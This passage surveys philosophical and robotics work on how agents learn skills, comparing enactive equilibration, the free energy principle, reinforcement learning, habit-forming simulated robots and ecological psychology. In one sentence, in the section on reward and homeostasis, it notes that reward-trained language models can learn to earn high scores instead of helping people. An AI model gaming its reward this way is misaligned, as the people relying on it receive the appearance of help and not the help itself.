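Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer anticipate two replies from a defender of the free energy principle. The defender could treat a whole life as one long steady state, in which a person moves between regimes that existed from the start. These moves would then have to follow fixed statistics, which would make every activity a routine, but someone learning to drive is not following a routine. Or the defender could claim only that people pass through many local steady states, with no fixed list of them. But then the principle would not explain what starts a transition or which norms guide it, and learning happens during the transitions. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer don't claim to have proved that the two approaches are incompatible, and they accept that free energy models are useful in particular cases.

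Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, reply that the principle covers two very different sorts of system. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can fall into step, and each can be described as inferring the other's motion, but neither can act to change it. Living things select sequences of actions by the free energy they expect to result, which depends on how well the outcome would match their preferences and how much they would learn. Exploring can raise free energy for a while, so an organism has to balance exploration against getting what it needs. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that this balance requires metastable dynamics, in which patterns of coordination keep forming and dissolving, and that the behavior of a metastable system depends on its history.

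A simulated bacterium by Tschantz and colleagues (2020) illustrates how actions are selected. It learned to find food by alternating between runs and tumbles. It tumbled as long as it learned enough from tumbling, and ran when it expected to gain more from running.

This does not fully answer the objection. A metastable system can keep moving among patterns that were possible from the start, and the bacterium ends with the same two actions it began with. Kiverstein and colleagues concede that most existing models specify the possible actions beforehand and that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models their argument calls for. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) describes a related difficulty. If an agent's model of its world is wrong in some way that matters, the agent cannot reduce its free energy to a satisfactory level, however often it tries.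 It needs an adequate model first, but Piaget was trying to explain how a learner acquires new ways of dealing with the world.

Kiverstein and colleagues have a better reply: scientific models idealize, so an organism can depart from the steady state for a time and still fit the model on average. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer had already answered that a principle with such exceptions is not universal, and that another theory is needed to determine when the exceptions occur. They compare this to deducing the shape of the Earth from a theory that assumes it is flat. That is a good answer to the claim of universality, but it doesn't count against free energy models of particular skills. The 2014 equations are also an idealization, because their lists of variables are fixed.

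### Reward, prediction error and homeostasis

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, the reinforcement learning researchers Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask whether an agent can evaluate its own behavior and whether the norms it uses are its own. In their view, a reinforcement learning agent can evaluate its own behavior, because it gathers its own data by acting and judges its actions by what they lead to over time. A simple controller only registers its current distance from its target. But the reinforcement learning agent's norms are not its own, because its reward function comes from outside.

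Rafiee and Sutton also point out that most systems perceive first and act afterward, and that their designers treat the body as an implementation detail. Some researchers reward agents for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings, which brings the standard closer to the agent, but Rafiee and Sutton think full autonomy has not yet been achieved. They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, but suggest battery charge, intact hardware and learned competence as candidates.

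Rafiee and Sutton place large language models further from the enactive ideal. In their view, these models learn by imitating patterns in human-generated data and cannot evaluate their own outputs without external signals. In 2026, developers also train such models with rewards, and a model trained this way can learn to earn high scores rather than to help people. These rewards also come from outside the model, so Rafiee and Sutton's point about the source of the standard still holds.

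Their complaint about external signals is weaker. When a model runs a program it wrote, a crash is an external signal, but so is a ball that fails to come back to the player's hand. Neither point shows how capable a model can become, since a learner can get extremely good at meeting a standard someone else has set.

Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, compares three kinds of model of how an agent becomes attuned to the regularities around it:

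- In reward models, the surroundings supply rewards as a special kind of input, separate from ordinary sensations.
- In prediction-error models, the surroundings supply only sensations. The agent compares them with what it predicted and generates its own reward from the result. Pak names the free energy principle as the most prominent justification for this view.
- In homeostatic models, the agent keeps its internal variables within certain limits, with no explicit reward.

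All three kinds can produce attunement. Pak is surprised that homeostatic agents can arrive at optimal behavior without explicitly optimizing anything. For example, a simulated agent by Egbert and Barandiaran learned to bounce a ball just by trying to repeat its own past movements. Kelso and Fuchs modeled a baby whose arm is tied by a ribbon to a mobile, treating the arm as an oscillator that maintains its own rhythm. They used the model to predict that only two patterns of play would be stable, and Pak reports that experiments have supported this.

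Homeostatic models come closest to equilibration, because their designers don't give the agent a target for the particular skill it develops. But the designers still choose the limits the agent must stay within, or build in a tendency to repeat itself, and one could write the agent's distance from those limits as a loss. The agent's norms are only partly intrinsic. Egbert and Barandiaran built in the tendency to repeat, but their agent's bouncing developed from its own history with the ball. Pak adds that few models of attunement have tried to address the experimental data directly.

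## Evidence, robot models and the step to whole agents

For their 2014 paper, Di Paolo and colleagues drew on other people's studies of human learning, chiefly Kohler's work with goggles and a coordination experiment by Kostrubiec and colleagues. They ran no experiments or simulations of their own. Both studies predate the dynamical version of Piaget's theory, so neither was designed to test it. Researchers have since come closer to implementing parts of the theory in simulated robots.

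### Kohler's goggles

When Kohler's participants first put on the goggles, objects seemed to move in unexpected ways, and solid things looked rubbery. Di Paolo and colleagues summarize his reports of the recovery, which was slow and followed an order. Skills that involved touch or moving the whole body came back first. Wearers could walk, reach and avoid obstacles almost perfectly while still judging that what they saw was wrong. Next, they usually began to see things correctly if they could relate them to their own bodies, such as their face in a mirror or their shadow on the floor. Even then, some parts of what they saw were corrected before others. A wearer might see a car in the right place and moving in the right direction, but with the letters on its license plate still reversed. Skills also didn't transfer between activities, so someone who had relearned left and right for walking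 or cycling still had to relearn them for reading.

Kohler described this as a change in perceptual habits. Di Paolo and colleagues equate these habits with sensorimotor strategies, and the change with equilibration. A wearer starts with her usual reaching movements, which fail because what she sees no longer matches what she feels her arm doing. She keeps trying until her hand reaches the object, which closes the scheme, though her first successes are unstable. Schemes recover separately because each has to close on its own. The world looks coherent only when the schemes have also adapted to one another, as in Piaget's second and third kinds of equilibration, and Di Paolo and colleagues allow that this may never fully happen.

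The findings count against the idea that the brain learns to flip the image back and so corrects everything at once, but they don't favor equilibration over error minimization. When a reach misses, the wearer learns roughly how far off she was, so a learner that minimizes errors should also recover reaching early, and practice at reaching would not teach it to read.

The order of recovery is also a little awkward for the sensorimotor approach. If seeing properly consists in mastery, it is odd that someone can move around almost perfectly and still see things wrongly. Di Paolo and colleagues can answer that walking and reading letters are different skills, mastered separately. That answer fits the reports, but it is hard to test unless the skill can be measured without asking the wearer how things look. It is also less certain that vision recovers than that action does, because anyone can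 watch a person walk, but the evidence about sight consists of the wearers' own judgments.

Kohler's reports also give mixed support to the claim that accommodation needs chance. Di Paolo and colleagues support random search by citing fast grasping, where deliberate compensation did not work in the long run. But they also note that goggle wearers often began with deliberate strategies that later became automatic.

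The evidence is better on the separate question of whether a learner has to move for herself. Pak describes an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) in which an active cat's view changed with its own movements, while a passive cat had no control over how it moved. Only active cats learned to recognize the edge of a visual cliff, an apparent drop in the floor. This experiment comes closer than the early camera trials to separating the benefit of steering from the benefit of extra views.

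Pak also describes a study by Bermejo and colleagues in which blindfolded people identified shapes with a device that turned camera images into sounds. They tried many movements at first, then settled into alternating between two or three. Pak considers this sequence, from variable behavior to a stable pattern that then improves, nearly universal. One would expect it from equilibration, but a reinforcement learner that explores first and exploits later would behave in much the same way.

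### Stability as a guide

Kostrubiec, Zanone, Fuchs and Kelso (2012), in *Beyond the blank slate*, followed individual people as they learned a new sensorimotor skill. According to Di Paolo and colleagues, they found that how each person learned depended on the coordination patterns that person already had. If the new pattern was similar enough to an existing one, the person gradually modified the old one. If not, a new form of coordination appeared abruptly through a bifurcation, a qualitative change in the patterns that a system can sustain.

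The gradual route resembles a set B growing into B₁, and the abrupt one resembles the appearance of a new scheme O₂. Both fit Piaget's principle that learning starts from what the learner can already do, but so does error minimization. A program that reduces its loss step by step starts from its current parameters, and if the loss has several low points, those parameters affect which one it reaches.

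Di Paolo and colleagues' evidence that stability can guide learning comes from the same experiment, and it doesn't rule out that errors can guide learning too. The participants were also supposed to learn a particular coordination, so the result concerns how people reach a standard and doesn't show whether the standard is their own.

Comparing the two guides would require a task in which they lead to different behaviour. Suppose a learner can hold a steady rhythm slightly off the target, but can match the target only with an unstable one. If stability guides her, she should drift toward the steady rhythm even when she knows it is off, whereas if error guides her, she should keep returning to the accurate one. As Di Paolo and colleagues describe it, Kostrubiec and colleagues' result is a reason to count stability as a guide, but does not yet justify ruling out error.

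### Robots that form habits

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, asked how a pattern of behavior could keep itself going. They compare a habit to a path across grass, which lasts because people walk on it and which people walk on because it is there. Their simulated robot stores memories of how its sensing and moving changed in various situations. When it meets a similar situation, it moves in a similar way. The weight w of each memory changes as

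dw/dt = −1 + 10d

where d is 1 if the robot's present state matches the memory exactly, and falls quickly toward 0 as the two differ. A memory therefore fades unless the robot keeps coming back to it. To hold its weight, d has to average 0.1. With the settings Egbert and Barandiaran chose, a memory that the robot never revisited would lose about 85% of its original strength in 1,000 units of simulated time.

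In the first experiment, a training program drove the robot back and forth near a light for 20 time units. The robot's own controller then took over and continued the same movement. When the researchers put the robot back at its starting point, it soon resumed the routine. In a second experiment, robots practiced approaching or avoiding a light for 100 time units. They kept doing this for longer than the memories from training could have stayed effective without renewal.

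Neither experiment used a reward, but in both, the training program supplied the behavior. The results show much more about how a habit can last than about how a learner acquires a useful one.

*Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, a later study by Egbert and Barandiaran (2022), involved no training. They put each two-wheeled robot in an arena with a moving source, which some robots could see and others could hear. The robots moved at random in unfamiliar states. They formed several distinct habits, some of following the source and others of avoiding it, and one robot returned to an early habit after a long break. These results come from one seeing and one hearing robot, which the researchers picked from ten of each kind because they showed a wide variety of habits. Some of the others quickly fell into a single routine and stayed in it.

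A seeing robot and a hearing robot could both learn to circle the source, but their patterns of sensing and moving were quite different. To find out whether the difference came from the senses or just from individual habits, Egbert and Barandiaran compared 50 runs of each kind. Robots with the same sense used their motors in more similar ways than robots with different senses did. The controller was the same in every run, so the difference came from the sensorimotor contingencies, even though the controller contained no model of them. This supports O'Regan and Noë's claim that the senses differ in their contingencies, but only as a claim about behavior, since it is not evidence that the robots experience anything.

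These habits have something like closure, because each one lasts by bringing back the conditions for its own repetition. The robots can also absorb small disturbances, since their memories draw them back toward familiar states. But if the environment stops supporting a habit, the controller has no mechanism for detecting which step failed and changing it until the cycle closes again. The habit fades and another takes its place, whereas a Piagetian learner would try to repair it.

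Another robot, described in Woolford and Egbert (2022), *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, does attempt repairs. It is probably the source of Pak's example of an agent that learns to bounce a ball and avoid a diamond, although this robot catches circles and Woolford and Egbert discuss ball bouncing only to explain the model. Pak credits the example to Egbert and Barandiaran's 2022 study, which contains no such experiment.

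The robot slides left and right while circles and diamonds fall toward it one at a time. Its controller is a network of units, each of which handles one stage, such as the stretch between seeing an object and either touching it or losing sight of it. A unit repeats movements it has used before, or moves at random if it has no similar memory. The controller then reinforces those movements if the next stage also ends in the usual way, and inhibits them if it doesn't.

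Woolford and Egbert arranged the world so that a circle came back soon if the robot caught it, but had three times as far to fall if the robot missed. For diamonds it was the other way round. A long wait broke the usual sequence of stages, so the robot could keep the sequence going only by catching circles and avoiding diamonds. Across 64 runs, the robot caught 37% of circles in the first 20 descents and 97% in the last 20, while the share of diamonds it avoided rose from 76% to 99%. When Woolford and Egbert swapped the rules for the two shapes, the robots learned to catch diamonds and avoid circles.

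This comes closer to equilibration than the earlier models. The break in the sequence is a lacuna, and the robot responds by changing its stored movements until the cycle closes. But Woolford and Egbert fixed the stages and the links between them in advance, so the model does not explain how an agent could mark off the stages of a scheme for itself. The robot also cannot learn to treat a long wait as normal, however often it happens. Piaget described three ways of dealing with a disturbance: ignoring it, compensating for it and anticipating it. Woolford and Egbert say their robot can only compensate.

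Nothing scores the controller on catching circles, but it does mark each stretch of movement with a 1 or a 0, depending on whether the sequence held. Whether it learns without a reward therefore depends on how reward is defined. Woolford and Egbert concede that in this experiment the mechanism does the same job as an external optimizer, because they built the task into the network and the world. They argue that the same mechanism would settle on stable behavior in other worlds too, whereas a fitness function selects only for the behavior its designer had in mind.

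That is a real difference, but stable behavior need not be skillful. In 16 further runs, the robots met only diamonds, and most of them came to drive at full speed in one direction. This let them avoid every diamond without looking at it, much as a player could meet a loose standard for bouncing a ball by resting her hand on it while it lies on the floor. When the robots also had to catch circles, this strategy no longer worked, and they had to look at the shapes. A demanding environment can partly replace the target that a designer sets in error minimization, although here the designers had also built the environment.

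### Two agents with one skill in common

The robots and the learner in the 2014 equations are both simple. Di Paolo and colleagues formalize a single scheme that interacts with the environment and may split in two. They acknowledge that a real person has a vast number of skills that affect one another, and that they have not worked out how those skills become stable together.

Di Paolo and his colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that the step to whole agents is more than a matter of scale. Two agents have exactly the same feeding scheme, with the same coordinations, the same responses from the world and the same transitions. One can do nothing else, while the other has many skills for other situations. According to the sensorimotor approach, the second agent may perceive much more than the first even while both are feeding, because perception depends on what a perceiver could do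 as well as on what she is doing. For example, a bottle is something to hold for a baby who can grasp as well as suck, but not for one who can only suck.

This creates a difficulty for their definition of mastery. They count a single scheme as mastered when it is sufficiently equilibrated, meaning that it has accommodated most systematic disturbances. Both agents meet that definition equally well, so it may capture mastery of feeding but not the mastery that is supposed to explain what each agent perceives.

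Someone who doubts that unused skills affect perception could say that the two agents perceive the same thing and differ only in what they would do next. If the bottle slips, the first agent can only go on sucking, while the second can catch it. This shows a difference in ability, which counts as a difference in perception only for someone who already accepts the sensorimotor approach. The approach also has to limit which skills affect perception, or learning to ride a bicycle would change how milk tastes. Di Paolo and colleagues restrict the claim to skills that may be relevant to the situation, but they don't explain what makes a skill relevant.

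Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran addressed the missing step to whole agents in their book *Sensorimotor Life* (2017). As Woolford and Egbert summarize their answer, an agent at the level of sensing and moving is a self-sustaining network of schemes. One scheme can support, inhibit or depend on another. For example, grasping a bottle makes feeding possible, and bottle-feeding gives the baby practice at grasping. The network counts as an agent in its own right if, as a whole, it changes how it interacts with the world to maintain these relations.

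In a network of schemes, an action goes well or badly depending on whether it helps maintain the network, not just on whether its own cycle closes. Woolford and Egbert point out that this standard may conflict with the body's survival. For example, a person's breaks, friendships and ways of calming down can all help keep her smoking, even as smoking damages her lungs.

With the network in place, the two feeding agents are no longer alike, because the same scheme has a different role in each. But Woolford and Egbert call the idea that an agent could consist of its own acts a challenging conceptual puzzle. If the schemes make up the agent, the agent can't also be something separate that chooses among them. The robot experiments don't resolve this puzzle. Egbert and Barandiaran's robots each developed several habits, but the researchers left for later how a robot might maintain the whole set.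 Woolford and Egbert's robot did maintain a network, but the researchers had built that network themselves.

### Construction or attunement

In *Extended Skill Learning*, Baggs, Raja and Anderson (2020) contrast this view with ecological psychology, the tradition James Gibson founded. Enactivists hold that a learner constructs new ways of acting, whereas ecological psychologists hold that she becomes attuned to possibilities and information already there in her surroundings. On the ecological view, the end point of learning therefore exists, in a sense, before she begins.

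Baggs and colleagues doubt that construction is enough. They ask why people end up so alike if each learner only reorganizes herself in response to what she meets. Children come to speak the language of those around them, and infants who crawl well go on to walk. The move from crawling to walking is especially hard for equilibration to explain, because the theory describes how a scheme changes when something disturbs it. A good crawler's scheme already closes, and walking looks more like an opportunity she pursues than a disturbance she has to absorb.

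But they see a similar problem for attunement. If people can learn only what their surroundings already make possible, it is hard to explain how anyone invents a recipe or a joke. Enactivists also object that ecological explanations take the learner's goal for granted. Ecological psychologists can explain how an infant who is trying to stand keeps her balance, but not why she is trying to stand. Baggs and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own account.

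They propose combining the two views by treating a skill as a property of the learner and her surroundings together. When an infant pulls herself up on a chair, the chair is part of how she balances. When she lets go, she relies instead on seeing the whole scene shift as she sways. In one experiment, toddlers standing in a room with movable walls often fell over when a wall came toward them, even though the floor stayed still.

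Newborns held upright make stepping movements, which usually disappear at about two months. Esther Thelen and her colleagues brought the movements back by holding a three-month-old in water or a seven-month-old over a treadmill. They concluded that the infants had stopped stepping because their legs had put on weight faster than muscle, not because they had lost a skill.

Di Paolo and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. Their equations already allow a change in the surroundings to restore a coordination, as the water does here, and *Sensorimotor Life* describes schemes as involving the world as well as the body. Their 2014 paper also partly answers why people turn out alike, since they expected similar bodies and social constraints to narrow what people learn.

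The theory's best explanation for why infants who crawl well still start walking is probably Piaget's second kind of equilibration, between one scheme and another. Infants like to carry things, and crawling takes up their hands. Crawling can therefore work well as a scheme and still clash with carrying, and walking removes the clash. If this is right, infants who often try to carry things should give up crawling sooner than infants who don't.
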